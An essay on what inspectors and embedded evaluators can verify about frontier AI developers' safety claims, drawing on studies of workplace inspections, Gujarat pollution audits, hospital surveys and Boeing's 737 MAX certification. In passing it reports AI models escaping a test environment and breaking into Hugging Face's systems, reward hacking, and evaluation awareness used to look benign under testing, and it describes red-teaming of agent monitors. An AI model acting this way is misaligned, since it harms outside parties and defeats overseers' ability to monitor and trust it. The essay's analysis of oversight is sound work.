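# What Regulators Can Verify Through Access to AI Developers' Internal Processes

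## What it means to verify a developer's safety claims

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They claim, for example, that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, that monitoring software would catch a misbehaving model, or that staff run certain tests before every release. Outsiders have mostly had to trust these safety claims or test a nearly finished model through the same kind of interface that customers use. Verifying a claim takes evidence that would look different if the claim were false, and most of that evidence consists of information on the developers' own computers and what their employees know.

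In 2026 some developers began to allow embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sent a staff member into Anthropic for three weeks in March to attack the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts these as the first two embedded assessments. In September the chief executives of both companies promised more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work at the company, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of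 embedded assessments* named four outside organizations.

Governments are pushing in the same direction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to bring in independent evaluators, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Part of the motive is that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or checked the summer's break-ins, as Holz pointed out in *Who checks what AI can do?*

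### How a developer builds a model, and what records remain

A developer starts by collecting data, using a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, to copy public text. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* describes how website owners can block it. Engineers add other sources, remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want the model to learn. This work produces lists of sources, filtering code and dated versions of the dataset.

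Pretraining comes next. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting a neural network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts text well. The run leaves behind its code and settings, logs of errors and computing use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save during training.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever behavior scored well. A model can learn to earn high scores without doing the task, so the grading code, the scores and the many transcripts matter to a safety inspector. The training pipeline consists of data, code, reward signals, computing runs and checkpoints.

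Developers run internal evaluations of their models throughout development to measure dangerous abilities, look for deception, or try to break the safeguards. These evaluations leave records such as test questions, transcripts and scores, including scores from tests that the developer ran and then dropped. Staff use the results to write a risk report, which gives the developer's argument and evidence about how dangerous its models are. Managers then decide whether to release the models, and minutes and approvals record their decisions.

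Employees often use models to write code and run experiments well before release. This use produces activity logs, permission settings, monitoring alerts, and notes on any response to those alerts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

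OpenAI's list of what its assessors can access covers checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would add governance records and records of how a company allocates its computing power, which OpenAI's list does not mention.

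### Four questions for an inspector

If a developer claims that it monitors its internal agents for sabotage, an inspector can ask four questions about that claim. The inspector learns very little about the others from a good answer to one.

Regulators can verify that a procedure exists by reading a document. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets out its processes for handling risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Documents like this take little effort to check or to produce.

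To check whether people followed a safety procedure, an inspector needs records from a particular month showing which alerts fired, who opened them, and how long that took. Because the developer's own staff and systems made these records, a careful inspector will compare them with something harder to change afterwards, such as automatic timestamps or the recollections of the engineer who was on duty.

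A monitor can miss most sabotage even if staff review every alert within the hour. Only an experiment in which an agent attempts sabotage can show how often the monitor raises an alert. METR ran an exercise of this type during three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even a good experiment supports only limited claims. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading AI evaluations as a biologist reads a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attacks, the inspector has learned only how it handles attacks similar to those 100.

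Verifying completeness means checking whether the developer left anything out. For example, a monitor might cover the main coding tool but miss a research team's agents because nobody connected their cluster to it. An inspector cannot establish completeness by examining only the material the developer hands over, however carefully. The inspector needs either an independent total, such as all the chip-hours used in a month, to compare with the runs the developer disclosed, or the freedom to search for omissions directly.

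Current practice is weakest on completeness. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by four levels of assurance. Near the bottom, auditors rely on what the company tells them, while at the top they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the best existing practice was at the lowest level, and the top two levels were not yet feasible.

Real claims tend to combine these questions. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, is to assess four claims at OpenAI, including one that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. That claim covers everything the models did, so to confirm it, Apollo would have to know both that the monitors detect subversion when it happens and that the logs are complete.

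Developers' claims can be verified only if they are definite enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks they mostly are not. She thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing, and that outsiders should form hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the whole assessment around confirming or refuting the developer's stated claims. Cotra seems right about the claims companies usually publish, since almost any evidence would be consistent with "we have robust monitoring". The four claims at OpenAI are narrower, and evidence could count against them, but she is also right that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

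### Kinds of access

Which of the four questions an inspector can answer depends on the inspector's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, which lets the evaluator examine the network's internal activity and retrain the model to see how it then behaves. One argument for deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this ability could let a deceptive model look benign under examination.

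What evaluators can verify also depends on how much time they have. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before its release in 2025. Evaluators with more than twenty working days can design their own tests, find flaws in them and rerun them.

Even unlimited access to a model reveals only facts about the model, not whether the company's monitors were running on a given day. To check that, an inspector needs access to the company's documents, staff and live systems. Documents show what the company intended and what it recorded. With access to live systems, an inspector can check those records against the systems themselves and try to break them.

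Employees can tell an inspector where to look. They "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx objects that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, so these conversations are more useful for finding problems than for proving them publicly.

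"Employee-like access" therefore covers a wide range, and some arrangements fall outside it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access does not qualify. The nonprofit gets six weeks with a handful of models, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests and a large number of transcripts. Because it gets only a selection of the tests, Transluce can judge the quality of what it sees but not whether the worst results are included. It plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused, which would show readers where some of the gaps are.

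### What a pass is worth

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could degrade into a "checkbox exercise". The result is usually called compliance theater, meaning activity that satisfies an inspector without making the inspected activity safer.

Let *p* be the probability, before the inspection, that a developer has a serious problem. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the inspection finds such a problem if it exists. Assume for now that the inspector never raises a false alarm. The probability of a serious problem after a pass is then

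$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have a serious problem, so that *p* is 10%. An inspection with a detection rate of 80% catches 80 of them. The other 20 pass along with the 900 sound developers, so the probability that a developer who passes has a serious problem is 20 out of 920, or about 2%. If the detection rate is only 20%, 80 bad developers pass, and the probability is 80 out of 980, or about 8%. If the detection rate is zero, the probability stays at 10%, and a pass provides no evidence of safety.

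Both inspections result in a "pass". A reader who mistakes the weak inspection for the strong one will underestimate the remaining risk almost fourfold, so a published result means little without some estimate of *d*. Almost no such estimates exist for AI. Producing them would require trials in which someone plants a known problem and counts how often inspectors find it.

Tests for dangerous abilities are also likely to have low values of *d*. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that such tests set a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that correctly answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions. But it may do much better in real use, with tools and approaches the testers did not think of, so failing to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

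Repeating inspections helps only if they miss problems independently of one another. Seven independent inspections that each detect 20% of serious problems would together catch about 79%, nearly as many as one strong inspection. But if all seven inspectors read the same documents, they will miss the same problems, and the last six will add almost nothing.

False alarms further weaken the evidence a pass provides. If inspectors fail sound developers as often as they fail unsound ones, the probability after a pass is again *p*.

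### Finding problems and deterring them

So far we have treated *p* as constant, but inspections can also change it, because a developer that expects inspectors may fix problems before they arrive. This deterrence can make the world safer even when the inspectors find nothing.

Detection deters developers only if it leads to a penalty. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and the fine for lacking it is $10 million. If the detection rate is 20%, the expected fine is $2 million, and a developer that cares only about money will skip the precaution. At 80%, the expected fine is $8 million, and the developer will pay for the precaution. The developer could also make the problem harder to detect, which lowers the detection rate *d*, leaves *p* unchanged, and may cost less than either the precaution or the expected fine.

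Deterrence also works only on problems that the developer knows about or could easily discover. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the gaps in its monitoring, someone had to find them before the threat of a fine could prompt a fix. This limit probably matters more for AI than for older industries, because developers do not fully understand what their models will do. It also makes a clean inspection record hard to interpret, since repeated passes could mean that developers fixed problems in advance, that they had none to fix, or that inspectors cannot detect the problems that exist.

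### Regulators and invited evaluators

Penalties mostly come from regulators, who also have legal power to demand information and often to enter premises. Under US law, government inspectors work inside nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses whether or not the owners want them there.

No evaluator working inside an AI company under the 2026 arrangements has that standing. Most of those admitted so far come from private nonprofits such as METR and Redwood, and they are there by invitation. Commercial firms are joining them. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, sells tools for examining models' internals, and Mowshowitz remarks that its assignment looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership with a consulting company that helps businesses deploy AI. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars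 in evaluation capacity over five years. The same day, more than a hundred researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to control their own reports and have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Government evaluators are not necessarily regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes them as research and standards bodies, and the company works with them under voluntary agreements. Illinois has a mixed arrangement in which the law requires an audit but the developer hires the auditor.

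According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before. METR got both by invitation, without a subpoena. Critics answer that evaluators cannot risk offending the companies that invite them. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on companies for access and have no standard to enforce.

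OpenAI's terms give that criticism some support. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who may enter, decides on their requests for more access, and bars them from publishing results about models that it uses only internally. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also tell the public that the restrictions affected its conclusions, but it cannot fine OpenAI or order the company to stop a training run.

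## What controlled studies show about inspections

Safety inspectors often go where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether their visits improve safety. The workplaces they visit tend to have more injuries than the ones they skip, though the visits did not cause those injuries. Injury rates also tend to fall soon after a spike, so when a serious accident prompts a visit, the improvement that follows might have happened anyway. Controlled studies address both problems by comparing inspected sites with similar uninspected ones, preferably with the inspected sites chosen at random. Researchers have done such studies on workplace injuries, factory pollution and hospital deaths. There are still too few frontier AI developers, and too few inspections of them, to do the same for AI.

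### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 uninspected controls in the same industry and region with similar numbers of employees. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the controls, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in injuries runs from about 2% to 18%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced firms' employment, sales or credit ratings, or caused more of them to close.

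The researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the injury logs that employers must keep. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress of the same title, explained that inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the company to keep better ones, so a useful inspection can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. An inspection does not change anyone's incentive to record compensation claims. In the claims data, the fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

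The study falls a little short of a true experiment. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to find the controls themselves. Some controls may have been randomly selected but not inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. For these reasons CLEAR, a US Labor Department initiative that grades research, rated the causal evidence "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which CLEAR considered reassuring.

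A later study of a federal program largely answers this objection, because OSHA assigned some of the inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This implies that a typical workplace in the program would otherwise have had about 27. The earlier study found a similar percentage fall, although it covered a different agency and used a different control group.

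Neither figure includes deterrence, because the uninspected firms also knew that an inspector might come. Levine acknowledges that the California study's method cannot measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors never visit. The total effect of having an inspectorate could be much larger than 9%.

Levine also warned Congress about evidence from voluntary schemes. OSHA runs one for companies with good safety programs and reports that members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a company must have a below-average injury rate to join and to remain a member. If 100 firms with average injury rates adopted the scheme's methods and the methods had no effect, some firms would still have fewer injuries two years later by luck. Only those firms could join, so all the members would seem to have improved. AI developers that invite evaluators in also select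 themselves, so if they have fewer incidents than developers that keep evaluators out, the evaluators may not be the reason.

### Who pays the auditor

An inspection is useful only if the inspector reports what they found. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, most environmental auditors did not. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

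Before running the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues heard from regulators, auditors and plants alike that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

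The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also had engineers from independent colleges back-check a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. The engineers visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same place. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when it would happen. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings had matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

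Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without telling the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

| | Auditors reported | Back-checks found |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant chooses and pays the auditor** | | |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | about 85% | 56% |
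| Particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| **Random assignment, central pay, back-checks** | | |
| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | about 67% | about 62% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported almost three quarters of plants as "just below" the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, apparently because writing down a barely compliant number cost less than measuring a low one.

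The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both the old and reformed arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant where it had been assigned and centrally paid than at a plant that had hired it, so better auditors are unlikely to explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Moderate violators changed little, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest audit. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received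 a closure warning or lost their electricity or water in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

The pollution estimate is less robust than the honesty estimate. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations and their other samples were bad too. In a given year, around three in ten plants under either arrangement filed no audit, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file.

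Because the reforms came as a package, the experiment cannot show which part caused the results. Accuracy pay may have mattered, since reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, with no such jump in the control group. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency as long as plants hired them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

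Duflo and colleagues knew of no auditing market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor, and the Illinois law on AI audits also has developers hire their auditors. The AI market differs from Gujarat's in one way that might help. Well-known auditors have more to lose from a bad report than the dozens of little-known firms that competed on price in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests it is not enough without oversight. They seem to have in mind the credit rating agencies, a few famous firms that issued a great many wrong ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

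### Why more visits did little

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to plants. In an overlapping experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants improved their compliance only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator had chosen for itself. The regulator had focused on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten visits a year, while half of the plants received less than one. Because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators, visiting a moderately dirty plant would rarely have made the plant clean up.

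Duflo and colleagues estimated this discretion's effect on pollution by modeling a regulator that gets a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They fitted the model to the experiment's data and simulated other ways of assigning visits. They estimated that visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that random visits did little. The regulator's information was still poor, and the researchers calculated that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

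The American results, in which random inspections worked well, come from a different comparison. In California, the agency randomly selected sites from dangerous industries only, and the researchers chose controls that nobody had inspected in the previous two years, so they were comparing a visit with no recent visit. In Gujarat, the random visits were added to a system that already sent inspectors to the worst plants several times a year, so the remaining plants had less to gain. How much an inspection achieves seems to depend heavily on how many visits a site already gets and on what the regulator does with the findings.

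Targeting would have helped in the United States as well. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection, and calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and injuries are easier to predict than the benefit of an inspection.

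However, past injuries are an imperfect guide. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) describes a federal plan that selected workplaces whose rate of recorded cases had exceeded a cutoff. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, an article published by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, says that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many companies that turn out to comply fully. It says this approach also misses companies that under-report their injuries and those with hazards that have not yet caused serious harm. The article proposes looking for other warning signs, such as financial turmoil.

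The last of those gaps matters most for AI, because its most serious hazards have not yet caused the worst harm they could. A regulator that chose inspection targets based on past incidents would also spend most of its time at the developers that disclose incidents, which would give the others a reason not to disclose theirs.

Random inspections are useful for measurement even where they are a poor way to reduce harm. A regulator that visits only suspects cannot learn how common violations are among everyone else, or how accurate its suspicions are. In Gujarat, random visits were needed to show that the regulator chose its targets better than chance. A sensible program would probably target most visits and assign a minority at random.

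### Behavior while inspectors are present

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Inspectors watch how staff wash their hands, manage medicines and keep notes, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, used these visits to test whether care changes while inspectors are in the building. They studied patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, comparing those admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

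Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted at other times. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 people admitted in inspection weeks. The confidence interval almost reaches zero. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced. At major teaching hospitals, which prepare intensively for accreditation, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

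Nobody knows exactly why fewer patients died. The researchers found no significant change in infections or in most of the other problems that inspectors look for. In Miller's account for Harvard Medical School, *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggest that doctors and nurses pay closer attention when someone is watching. The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

An inspector therefore sees a hospital at its best, even when the visit is a surprise. The distortion here was small, since someone who judged American hospitals only by their inspection weeks would have underestimated mortality by less than 2%. But it is hard for a hospital to improve its patients' survival for just one week. An organization can distort other things far more easily, such as whether staff follow a checklist.

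The best direct test of surprise inspections, which are meant to limit this kind of preparation, found no benefit. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, gave 23 Danish public hospitals a date for a meeting with their managers and let them assume that inspectors would come two days earlier. Inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12, which were chosen at random. They scored each hospital on 113 indicators, with about 700 measurements per hospital. The researchers had expected surprise visits to find failings in 10% of measurements instead of 5%, but the surprised hospitals met the standards only 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

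Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in their trial. They had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Danish doctors were also complaining about how much work accreditation caused, and some managers may have chosen to do nothing. If nobody prepares for an announced visit, inspectors will find the same things on a surprise visit. Although the trial is decent evidence about friendly inspections, it is therefore weak evidence about inspections that can lead to a penalty.

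An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues also describe, suggested that more organizations would fail if inspectors gave only short notice. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that Australia ran another trial in 2017 and now requires short-notice assessment at all its hospitals. Short notice can mean as little as 48 hours. Surprise probably matters most where the inspected party has something to lose and something it can fix quickly, as Gujarat's plants did. Auditors booked their visits in advance even under the reformed system, and Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler at lower power on the day of the visit. Some of the remaining gap between the reformed audits and the unannounced back-checks may come from plants doing this while auditors honestly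 reported what they measured.

Evidence on whether accreditation makes hospitals safer in the long run is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five found none. Several of the favorable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards to hospitals that did not, but well-run hospitals might both comply more closely and have fewer deaths for other reasons. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement after accreditation in hospitals followed over time, and deaths in hospital may have risen. Accredited hospitals receiving sicker patients might explain any increase, but that explanation is less convincing because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

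### Few outcomes to count in AI

All these studies worked because the researchers had many outcomes to count, including thousands of injuries and pollution readings and more than a hundred thousand deaths. The worst AI risks provide no comparable data. If 20 frontier AI developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a regulator's inspections halved the risk at ten of them, the chance of no catastrophe in five years would be 47%. It would be 37% if the inspections were useless. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the inspections worked, even though halving the risk would be a much larger effect than Cal/OSHA's 9% reduction.

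A regulator could usefully count smaller incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions or monitors missing planted attacks. But nobody knows how closely these incidents track the chance of a catastrophe, whereas an injury or a ton of effluent is itself the harm. The developer also keeps the records, so, as with California's injury logs, a developer that improved its monitoring after an inspection would record more incidents and look more dangerous. The regulator would want records like workers' compensation claims, which people file for reasons unrelated to the inspection. Reports from companies whose systems a model has broken into are one candidate, though they cover only incidents that affect someone outside the developer.

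Back-checks seem to transfer best to AI, because they test whether a report is honest and accurate without waiting for harm. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or of a developer's internal evaluations, and compare the scores. A large discrepancy would be harder to explain away than in Gujarat, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day while a saved checkpoint stays the same. The tests would be harder to replicate, though. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures, but AI evaluators can get quite different results from one model by giving it different tools or instructions. The second team would therefore need the exact settings of the original test as well as the checkpoint.

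Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea from the economist Rahman that may suit AI even better. Rahman proposed that whoever employs an inspector should sometimes change the thing being inspected, secretly and at random, and see whether the inspector reports it. This would be hard to do with a river, but a regulator could do it with an AI developer. With the consent of a few executives, the regulator could plant a known gap in the monitoring of one research team's agents and see whether the auditors find it. Repeated often enough, such trials would give an estimate of the detection rate.

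Back-checks miss what the original audits leave out. In Gujarat, the engineers tested only the outlets and pollutants on the auditor's list, so neither they nor the auditor would have found a secret pipe. Rerunning a developer's tests likewise cannot show that those tests covered everything relevant.

Regulators also need to adapt random assignment and targeting. Gujarat had 473 plants and around 40 audit firms, while there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to visit them all. The regulator would instead choose which of the hundreds of training runs and research teams to inspect within each company. Gujarat's experience suggests that experienced inspectors should spend most of their time following their suspicions, and the rest on runs and teams drawn at random from a list the developer did not write. To limit staging, inspectors could ask for logs from weeks before the developer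 knew they were coming.

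## How Boeing's paperwork satisfied its regulator

The documents that Boeing kept for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, failed less blatantly than those of Gujarat's auditors, who often wrote down readings they had never taken. Documents describing an earlier version of the 737 MAX helped dangerous software pass the FAA's review of the plane, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Because one record did not exist, another 737 MAX could leave the factory without four bolts, and a panel blew out of it in flight in January 2024. Both cases test what a regulator can learn from process documentation, meaning records of a company's procedures and whether it followed them.

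### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies that its design meets the safety regulations. US law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, a unit of company employees approves designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. A dedicated FAA office oversees the unit and makes the decisions the FAA has not delegated.

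The FAA can hand over more of the certification work to the manufacturer as a project proceeds. Boeing's share of the MAX's certification plan rose from about a third to nearly 90% in three years, according to charts by the Transportation Department's inspector general that Negroni describes in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

Boeing also presented the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. For a changed product, the manufacturer must show that the new parts and anything they affect meet the regulations, but the FAA does not reassess the rest. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes. Boeing did not flag the flight-control software, MCAS, as one of them.

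### A safety assessment that fell behind

MCAS could move the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the airplane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and indicated to the FAA that it would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail. Boeing later found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. During test flights in 2016, it gave the software more power to push the nose down. According to the inspector general's timeline, summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing that change.

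The FAA's flight-test staff had learned of the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers had not. In January 2019, after the first crash and two months before the second, the FAA analyzed MCAS in detail for the first time. The Columbian reported that several FAA engineers said they had never before seen a full picture of how the system worked.

The FAA then asked experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that when MCAS changed, Boeing did not consistently update the hazard assessment, which rates how bad each possible failure would be, or the system safety assessment, which argues that the worst failures are rare enough. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which went to disconnected groups. Judging in hindsight, the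 reviewers believe that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabilizer, and that the analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

No one adequately rechecked the assumptions behind the safety case, either. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only 1.08 degrees in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance on reaction times, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer. On the two flights that crashed, MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to Gates,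 the assessment that Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about pilots' reactions, so even an FAA engineer who read it carefully would have had no chance to challenge them.

The reviewers also questioned a probability in the assessment. Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", so its probability could be at most 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure itself by 10⁻³ to account for how often the airplane would be flying in certain conditions, so the failure itself could have a probability as high as 10⁻⁴. The reviewers called this non-standard because they thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. They could not have found this problem from a summary that gave only the final number.

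Whether Boeing was careless or deceptive is still in dispute. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic majority's staff wrote, took the harsher view, finding that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the main factors the report identified. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

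Whoever is right about that, the more troubling finding for a regulator is that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established certification process, as the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021. An inspector who checked only whether they were following the procedure in 2017 would probably have passed them.

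### Four missing bolts

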